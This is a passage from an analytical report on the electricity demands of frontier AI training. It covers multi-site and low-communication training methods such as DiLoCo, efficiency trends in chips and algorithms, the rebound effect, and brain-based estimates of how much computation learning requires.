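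DeepSeek's figure is too pessimistic for this run, because V3 trained on far less data and the useful batch size grows with the dataset. Chips can also start sending parts of the gradient before they finish calculating the rest. So the design probably works, but it relies on extrapolating the batch-size rule well beyond any run with public details.

Slower signals would matter less. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between its two data centres, about twice what 1,000 kilometres of fibre should take. If each synchronisation of the 23-site ring also took twice as long as calculated, it would take about 240 milliseconds, which is still within the limit.

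Epoch AI's own earlier paper, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, raises a more serious objection. It estimated that, with the technology of the time, three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be inefficient because moving data would take longer than calculating with it. The 23-site run is two and a half times that size, and its design assumes that the problem of coordinating chips within each site is already solved. A single ten-gigawatt campus would face the same difficulty, so this is a reason to doubt any run of that size, whether or not it is split across sites.

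### Synchronising less often

Another approach is to let each site train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Google DeepMind. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for many steps. It then compares its weights with those it started from, and the sites average the differences:

> combined change = average over all sites of (weights at the last synchronisation − weights now)

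The software treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update a shared model. It also carries over part of the previous updates (momentum), which works much better than averaging the weights. Every site then continues from the new shared model. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

Unlike data parallelism, DiLoCo changes the calculation, because the copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations and averaging them does not give the weights a single run would have reached. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source replication with a 150-million-weight model, took 88,000 steps to match ordinary training, whereas the original had caught up by about 64,000. With few sites, DiLoCo can do better than data parallelism. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that, for the same amount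 of computation, DiLoCo's results get worse as developers add sites or wait longer between synchronisations.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduced peak traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronising them at different times. Chips can keep training while a fragment is being sent. The method also sends each value in 4 bits instead of 16. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that using 5 bits per value tripled the number of updates a link could carry.

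Rounding values this coarsely can greatly increase a model's error. In Reddy's simulation with 4 bits, the error was 1.8% higher than normal after 40 synchronisations and 86% higher after 640, because the sites' copies had drifted apart. The problem disappeared when the central computer applied the same rounded update it had sent to the sites. These tests used a model with only 22,000 weights, and nobody has yet measured how much precision a large language model needs late in training.

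In all these methods the sites still had to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team in April 2026, introduced a method that removes that requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which waits for a short grace period and then combines whatever has arrived. If one group fails, the rest carry on, and the failed group picks up the current weights when it returns.

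The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using eight groups. Without failures, it averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for a model trained with data parallelism. The researchers then simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average, so that a chip failed every 26 seconds. The failures barely changed the benchmark results. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version of data parallelism that can drop failed chips and continue, and 27% for one that can't.

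*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a larger test in which Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The connections between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. If the 23-site design could cut its bandwidth by the same proportion, the 6 petabits per second it needs would fall to about 25 terabits, an eighth of what the MAREA cable carries.

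The main uncertainty is whether the method works for much larger runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the 5-billion-weight run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that the method compares better with data parallelism as models grow. But a company about to spend billions of dollars on a run has little reason to risk even a small loss of quality when enough fibre to avoid it costs a few hundred million. Such methods are more attractive to a company that wants to use links it already has, or whose chips fail often.

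Methods that exchange data between sites less often matter most to groups without their own fibre. In one second, an office internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradient of a model with only about 560 million weights. Using these methods, volunteers and small companies have trained larger models over the internet, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the computation in such runs has been growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that runs as large as the leading companies' are technically feasible this way, but that these groups are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

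### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, much of the work is the model attempting tasks. Each attempt is a separate piece of inference, so chips in Texas and Ohio can work on different problems without waiting for each other. When an attempt ends, the site sends back the text and its score. A 10,000-token solution takes up tens of kilobytes, while the gradient from a single pretraining step in the ten-gigawatt example is about 140 terabytes.

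The developer still has to use the scores to change the weights, which requires close coordination, but one site can do that and then send the new weights to the others. Sending 72 trillion weights over a connection of one terabit per second would take about 19 minutes, and the other sites could keep working with the old weights until the new ones arrived. Their attempts would come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and if it were too outdated they would be less useful for training. That limits how slow the connection can be, but minutes of delay are far easier to accommodate than the quarter of a second in pretraining.

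Generating synthetic training data can be split across sites as easily as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects the two to take up much of the computation in a real ten-gigawatt run, but its design assumes only pretraining because that is the hardest case. If developers keep moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, they will have less need for a single enormous site, even if they use as much power overall.

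### Multi-site training in practice

Google has trained its leading models in more than one data centre since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes data parallelism between large groups of chips in different data centres, with more demanding communication kept inside each group. Google did the same for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), using several groups of 8,960 chips. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the system spent 93% of its time on useful work during that run, compared with 97% for the original Gemini at a smaller scale. Both runs used several data centres, so splitting alone can't explain the difference.

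These runs don't show that Google can train over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI suspects that the chips for Gemini 2.5 were in two to four neighbouring buildings and drew between 20 and 200 megawatts. In 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* described Google sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha, and another in Lincoln, 50 miles away. SemiAnalysis expected the sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

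Microsoft has built a larger multi-site system. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and has a dedicated fibre link to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft chose a distant second site because of land and power. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) states that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Neither source gives the speed of a run across both sites, so NVIDIA's smaller test is better evidence of how well training across sites works.

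Smaller companies can now buy access to a similar multi-site cluster. In October 2026 WhiteFibre began selling access to one that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

Even so, developers continue to build the largest campuses they can. Crusoe, for example, says that its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts. Splitting a run across sites adds long-distance links that can fail, and it requires more complicated software to save the model and schedule the work. Each site also needs its own permits, utilities and construction crews, and a cable across several states needs additional permits. A campus is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, while a new method that needs more communication might not work across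 them.

Epoch AI expects companies to divide their runs only when they can't get enough power in one place, which it thinks will happen above about 10 gigawatts. They would then probably use fewer, larger sites than the 23 in its example. Fairwater in Wisconsin should need about 2.7 gigawatts in 2028, including cooling, so four sites of that size could carry out the 10-gigawatt run. A ring of four sites would also be simpler to operate than a ring of 23.

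### What splitting relieves

Splitting a run removes the need to find ten gigawatts in one place. The largest transmission lines in the United States, which operate at 765,000 volts, carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a ten-gigawatt campus on the grid would need new lines in most locations. A utility may also refuse to build for such a large customer, because it could be left with the cost if the AI company failed. If a 500-megawatt customer failed, the utility could more easily find another buyer for the power.

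Splitting a run has a smaller effect on time to power. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and all 23 sites in its design are above that size. The developer would have to file 23 applications instead of one, and some would surely be late. But it could start training at the sites that were ready and add the others as they got power.

Decoupled DiLoCo tested a version of this with a 2-billion-weight model. Four groups of chips trained throughout, and up to twelve more joined for part of the time, as they might if they were otherwise idle at night. The extra groups cut training time by 38% without reducing quality, whereas under data parallelism they cut it by 20%. A developer could use the same method at sites that have to cut their power use when demand on the grid peaks, which would make the flexible connections described earlier easier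 to accept.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large centralised facilities are easy to detect. Dividing a run among smaller sites therefore also makes it harder to oversee by looking for large facilities.

Splitting the run across sites leaves its total electricity demand unchanged, or raises it slightly if synchronisation makes the run longer. The 23 sites would need as many power plants as one campus, and at least as many transformers. In the United States, ten gigawatts is about an eighth of the spare grid capacity that the Duke study found for loads that would switch off for the equivalent of 22 hours a year, and other data centres will be competing for that capacity. In the United Kingdom, ten gigawatts would be about 30% of average power generation.

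## Efficiency gains and why demand has risen despite them

Better chips and training methods reduce the electricity needed to train a model, whereas splitting a training run across sites does not. At recent rates, the energy needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. Developers use the savings to train more capable models, so the power drawn by the largest runs still roughly doubles each year.

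### More operations per joule

Leading AI chips have doubled their operations per joule about every two years, a gain of 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compares chips on 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates a gain of only 26% a year for a wider set of machine learning chips, but the largest training runs use the leading chips.

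Much of the gain comes from manufacturing. Chipmakers fit more and smaller transistors onto each chip, and smaller transistors take less energy to switch. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman also credits designs specialised for AI, such as the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once.

Developers also save energy by using numbers with fewer bits. The size of a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication needs about a quarter as many transistors as a 16-bit one. However, moving from 16 bits to 8 only about doubles a chip's theoretical speed. This gain comes on top of the 40% trend, but it can't continue for long, because halving 16 bits four times leaves a single bit, and training would probably fail well before that.

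### The physical limits

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

> E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times that minimum.

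Real chips can't get anywhere near Landauer's minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors. They added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

> energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

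A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit to store a bit reliably. Even a very simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Wires are harder to improve than transistors, because their capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007. Chips could save energy by running at a lower voltage, but if the voltage is too low, they leak too much current or stop working reliably.

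The researchers drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity. Their central estimate is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

At 40% improvement a year, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would take 16 years. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, so chips would reach the limit around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 given the factor-of-five uncertainty. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop the trend before 2030, but could well do so in the decade after.

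The true limit may be closer than estimated, because the estimate counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. On Ho and colleagues' figures for current chips, fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes as much energy as about 500 operations. The limit could also be further away, because the estimate leaves out reversible computing, which would recover some of the energy that chips now lose as heat but would require a very different kind of chip.

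At fivefold a year, the computation used in the largest training runs grows 200-fold in a little over three years, so a 200-fold gain in efficiency would offset only that period of growth.

### Measuring better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than chip efficiency because it has no natural unit. Researchers usually compare how much computation two methods need to reach the same performance:

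> compute-equivalent gain = computation with the old method ÷ computation with the new method

If a new method reaches an older model's test score with a third of the computation, the efficiency gain is threefold. The method includes the network's design, the training procedure and, in many estimates, the data.

Researchers can estimate the trend by finding the smallest training run that reached a chosen score each year, or by fitting a statistical model to many released models. Both methods lack data because companies seldom disclose how much computation they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, this comparison implies a fivefold gain every month, or 240-million-fold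 a year.

The usual figure of a threefold efficiency gain each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the pretraining computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to annual gains from 64-fold down to less than 1.5-fold.

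Recent estimates disagree even more. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, wrote in the February article that his best guess was now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes the later stages of training, where public data are especially poor. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates about 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. The economist Parker Whitfill, by contrast, has argued that the growth rate in the 2024 study could be up to nine times too high, because the study treated all developers alike when some have always had better methods than others.

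Experiments have found smaller efficiency gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and better recipes alone gave 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the two separate gains multiplied together.

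These runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a recent leading run, and the tests were easy. Patel and Han think many improvements to models were valuable mainly because they let developers train at larger scales without the run breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. Careful data filtering may also help small models more than large ones. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt the very high estimates, but it doesn't establish the rate for the largest runs.

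### Gains that depend on scale

An efficiency gain can also grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, these improvements gave less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research still left the total under 100-fold.

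They found most of the rest by repeating the comparison at different scales. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced them, processes many words in parallel. In the experiments it was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated a 352-fold gain from the first Transformers. Developers later learned to train smaller models on more data, which multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. All the other improvements the researchers counted multiplied it by only 2.6.

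The total efficiency gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The 2024 study left out scale-dependent effects because its data suggested they were negligible.

Gains of this kind can make progress look steady even when developers invent nothing new. For example, developers might keep using the same design, a Transformer that activates only part of its weights for each word, and train larger versions each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of two.

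The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and the researchers extended the trend by a factor of roughly 100,000 in computation. Small errors in the slope would greatly change the result, and LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since other research had already found that Transformers improve faster with scale in speech recognition.

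If the effect is as large as estimated, a shortage of power would limit computation and also slow progress in training methods. Researchers would have fewer chances to discover which methods work at large scale, and some known methods would never deliver their full benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computation to use them. The real effect is probably milder. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Scarce power would also give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

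### The same model three years later

For a model of fixed ability, the two kinds of saving multiply. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year and training methods 3-fold, the energy needed falls 4.2-fold a year:

> power after n years = power today ÷ (chip gain × algorithmic gain)ⁿ

After three years, the combined gain is 4.2³, or about 74-fold. A run that draws 1 gigawatt today would then draw about 14 megawatts for the same length of time, assuming the same utilisation and PUE. The result depends heavily on the algorithmic estimate.

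| Source of the algorithmic gain | Gain per year | Power after three years (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 94 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 39 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 14 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 0.4 |

Even the slowest of these rates would let a run that would otherwise need one of the world's largest sites fit in a fairly ordinary large data centre. A developer who kept the old chips would get only the algorithmic saving and would need 37 megawatts instead of 14.

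Some of the savings are available only after a larger model has been trained. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computation, but that 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Estimates of efficiency gains that include such models therefore understate the computation needed to reach an ability that no model has had before.

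### Where the savings go

In three years, new chips would let a gigawatt site do 2.7 times as much computation as it can today, and better methods would make each operation as useful as 27 are now. A developer could then reproduce today's best model on about a seventieth of the site's power. But that model would be three years out of date, and competitors would have used the same advances to train something better. Companies compete largely on having the best model, so they have strong reasons to use the whole site.

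Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured efficiency gains and growth in computation across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Over the same period, the computation used for the top-scoring models rose about 5,000-fold. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computation.

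The 5,000-fold figure exaggerates the contrast. If computation grew fivefold a year, it would have grown only about 50-fold in that time, so the earliest top-scoring models in the dataset must have been much smaller than the largest models of their day. That growth would be about as large as the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed score. Even so, developers used more computation for each generation, when they could have matched the earlier score with a fiftieth as much.

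Efficiency gains also help make larger runs possible. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that each further improvement in AI takes so much more computation than the last that progress depends on repeated efficiency gains. A one-gigawatt training run would need about 5.4 gigawatts if it used chips from five years earlier.

Electricity demand from the use of trained models has also risen despite efficiency gains. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Companies attracted about three times as many active users, and some new uses, such as video generation and software agents, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

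### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for steam power as it became cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies it to AI and gives two conditions for it to occur. Efficiency has to improve, and demand for computing has to be elastic, meaning people buy more of it when it gets cheaper.

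Elastic demand isn't enough to make total energy use rise. If the cost of a unit of computing falls in proportion to the efficiency gain, then:

> energy use after ÷ energy use before = (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)

If the elasticity of demand is 1, doubling efficiency halves the cost and doubles demand, so energy use stays the same. Energy use falls by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 41% if it is 1.5.

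If, as the IEA's figures suggest, energy per task fell tenfold while total electricity use rose by 50%, AI-focused data centres did the equivalent of roughly 15 times as much work. A demand elasticity of about 1.2 would produce that increase. But this estimate attributes all the growth to cheaper computing, when much of it would have happened anyway as models became more useful and companies invested heavily. The true elasticity could be below 1, in which case efficiency has slowed the growth of energy use.

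Better algorithms also reduce training costs more than gains in chip energy efficiency do. Because chips cost roughly ten times as much as their power, doubling a chip's energy efficiency without changing its price would cut the combined cost by less than 5%, hardly enough to create new demand. Halving the computation a run needs cuts nearly the whole cost in half, because the developer also needs half as many chips. Most of the rebound in training should therefore come from algorithms.

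The exception is a site that already has all the chips it can power. If the developer replaces them with chips that do 40% more computation per joule, it can do 40% more with the same power connection. It will almost certainly do so because power was the limit, so the site's electricity use won't fall.

### The DeepSeek test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared a few months earlier, and took less computation to train. Many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips and much less electricity than they had expected, and sold shares in suppliers of both.

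DeepSeek's efficiency was less exceptional than it looked. Epoch AI argues that if training methods improve several-fold a year, a company that starts a few months later should need much less computation, especially if it can learn from the earlier model's outputs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft, which specialised in small models, used it 60 times as efficiently. Their estimates for individual models vary far more, so R1 itself may have been more efficient than DeepSeek's average.

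Demand kept rising after DeepSeek released R1. The IT power of the largest AI site more than doubled between February and December 2025, though this is weak evidence by itself because companies had planned most of that construction before the release. Their later decisions are stronger evidence. A year after the release, when DeepSeek's methods were public and widely copied, the five largest spenders still planned to increase investment by 75% in 2026.

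The episode shows that a large efficiency gain does not always make companies build less, but it doesn't show that R1 caused them to build more, because nobody knows what they would have spent without it.

### When savings could outrun growth

Better algorithms reduce the power a run draws only if developers choose to perform fewer operations. The computation used in the largest runs is growing fivefold a year. With chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient and runs getting 10–20% longer each year, the power these runs draw would fall only if their computation grew by less than about 1.6-fold a year.

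OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, since OpenAI could scale up the new approach, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more computation.

Power demand would fall lastingly only if larger training runs stopped being worth their cost. That could happen if customers were satisfied with models from small runs, or if extra computation brought improvements that buyers hardly noticed. A lack of money could have the same effect, which is partly why Epoch AI considers growth in computation the main uncertainty after 2030. Faster algorithmic progress would not be enough, because it also increases what a developer can achieve with each gigawatt.

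If the power used by the largest training runs levelled off, their computation could still grow 1.6-fold a year. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, the combined gain would be 4.8-fold a year, compared with 15-fold now. An improvement that takes a year today would then take about 21 months, or longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods need larger runs. Total electricity demand could still keep rising, because cheaper and better models would attract more users.

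## Whether other ways of training would need less power

The shortage of power might end because developers find a way of training that needs far less of it. The argument has four steps:

1. A training run's power depends on how much computation it does.
2. The amount of computation depends on the method by which the model learns.
3. Developers may change the method, as they have before.
4. The power constraint may therefore be temporary.

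For a given chip and length of training run, power rises in proportion to computation. Hardware that used much less energy per operation would reduce the power needed for the same run, and several companies are trying to build it.

The learning method determines how much computation it takes to reach a given ability, but how much a leading developer uses also depends on its budget and its competitors. A more efficient method would reduce the power needed for that ability, though not necessarily the power that leading developers choose to use. Past efficiency gains have not reduced it. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that developers would not use the power they saved to train a better model.

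Training methods have changed before. Transformers replaced LSTMs after 2017, and reinforcement learning has more recently taken over part of what pretraining did. The electric power used by the largest training runs kept growing through both changes.

### What developers use their chips for

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, is already a small part of developers' chip use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6% respectively. The rest of the spending at all three went to experiments,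 synthetic data and unreleased models.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share of spending on final runs falls to about 12%. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments. None of the data is from 2026, and three companies are a small sample, but they differ in size and country, and all spent less than a quarter on final runs.

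Inference is taking a growing share of computing. At OpenAI, research and development used more computing than inference in 2024, but the two were about equal in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* describes the same trend across the industry and quotes a business professor who attributes part of the trend to reasoning models, which spend longer on each answer.

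Inference probably also took a larger share of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier, while its revenue, which comes mostly from people using finished models, was 14 times as high. Some of the revenue growth may also reflect higher revenue per unit of computing.

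These shares suggest that one run may need only a small part of a company's power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final runs, final runs would use an average of 95 megawatts over a year. Doing all of that year's final training in a single 100-day run would take about 350 megawatts, less than a fifth of the company's capacity. The one-tenth share is from 2024, though, and OpenAI could decide to put far more into one run.

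Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for one huge site because it is easier to spread over many. But it uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, a run needs three times as many chips as at 30% to do the same computation in the same time. Average power would rise less than threefold, since chips draw less than their rated power while waiting for data. But the developer still has to find sites for all the chips. The shift to reinforcement learning may therefore increase the total demand for electricity.

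### A brain and a ten-gigawatt run

People learn with far less energy than AI models use in training, which is the best reason to think that training could use less. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years it uses about 5 megawatt-hours, as much as an average US home uses in six months, and that covers everything the brain does, including controlling the body. A training run of 10 gigawatts for 100 days, larger than any yet done, would use 24 terawatt-hours, about 4.6 million times as much as the brain. Training Grok 3 used at most about 430 gigawatt-hours, roughly 80,000 times as much as the brain.

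The run may use more energy than the brain because it does more operations, because each operation takes more energy, or both. To separate the two, one has to estimate how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
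- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do roughly, such as the retina, and scales up from there.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy budget. By Landauer's principle, 20 watts at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which puts a ceiling on ordinary computation.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough to match the human brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These estimates assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. They also concern running a brain-like system, and training one could take far more computation.

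The table applies his range to the ten-gigawatt run, which does 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Brain's computation in 30 years (FLOP) | Operations in the run, relative to the brain | Energy per operation, relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 5 million times | 0.9 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 50,000 times | 90 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 500 times | 9,000 times |

On the middle estimate, most of the difference comes from the number of operations, so a better learning method could save more power than better hardware. On the highest estimate, the hardware matters more.

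The same uncertainty affects whether matching the brain's efficiency would take a new kind of chip. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about a sixth of the previous section's central estimate of the limit for ordinary chips. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, its efficiency would be about 17 times that limit.

### The case for far cheaper learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that someone will eventually find a learning method far more powerful than today's. The prospect frightens him, and he hopes it will take a long time. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything from experience. The instructions for building a brain fit into the genome, and humans invented farming, science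 and rocket ships with the same brain design. He concludes that there should be a fairly simple method behind human intelligence. In his view, large language models lack this method and compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

Byrnes guesses that AI with human ability and speed would need about one consumer gaming chip, even to train it from scratch. That would be a thousandth of the computation used to train large language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, a leading model of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Byrnes's figure comes to about 2.5 × 10²¹. On the hardware of the ten-gigawatt run, this would use a little over one megawatt-hour, about a quarter of what a human brain uses in 30 years.

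That is a very low estimate. Spread over 30 years, it comes to 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, about a quarter of the low end of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith's middle figure is nearly 400 times as high. Byrnes could still be right if the machine needed less experience than a person, or if its software were more efficient than the brain. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound. But his figure depends largely on his own views about what the brain computes, and neuroscientists don't agree on that.

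Even if the guess were a thousand times too low, training would need only about 500 kilowatts for 100 days, which an ordinary data centre could supply. The effect on electricity demand depends more on whether the method exists and how soon someone finds it. Byrnes says finding it will probably take 5 to 25 years, but adds that nobody really knows.

Byrnes also believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't defend that belief in the post. A method that needs much less power could exist even if today's methods can also reach superintelligence. Today's models might even find it, though Byrnes expects them to be at most useful tools in that search.

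### What evolution had already done

A newborn's brain already has wiring, instincts and a way of learning that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so counting only 30 years of the brain's energy use leaves out some of the energy that went into developing its abilities.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how large this part could be. In a 2020 draft report, which Epoch AI has summarised, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several estimates based on biology, all assuming the training methods of 2020, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

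| Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Equivalent in ten-gigawatt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human life, from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 0.2 |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% | 2,000 |
| Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 600,000 |
| Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% | 200 million |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 20,000 |
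| All evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 trillion |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these estimates are much too low. She considered the largest source of uncertainty to be how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model, which ranges from seconds to decades.

Her figure for a human life is 10,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for 30 years. She adjusted it upwards partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. All the figures are also out of date, because they are based on the methods of 2020. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, the figures should be about 700 times lower today.

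The evolutionary figure of 10⁴¹ is a poor guide to how much computation researchers would need. It comes from assuming that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm. It includes all of these animals, even any that had no bearing on the human brain. Evolution also searched largely by chance, while training software calculates which way to change each weight.

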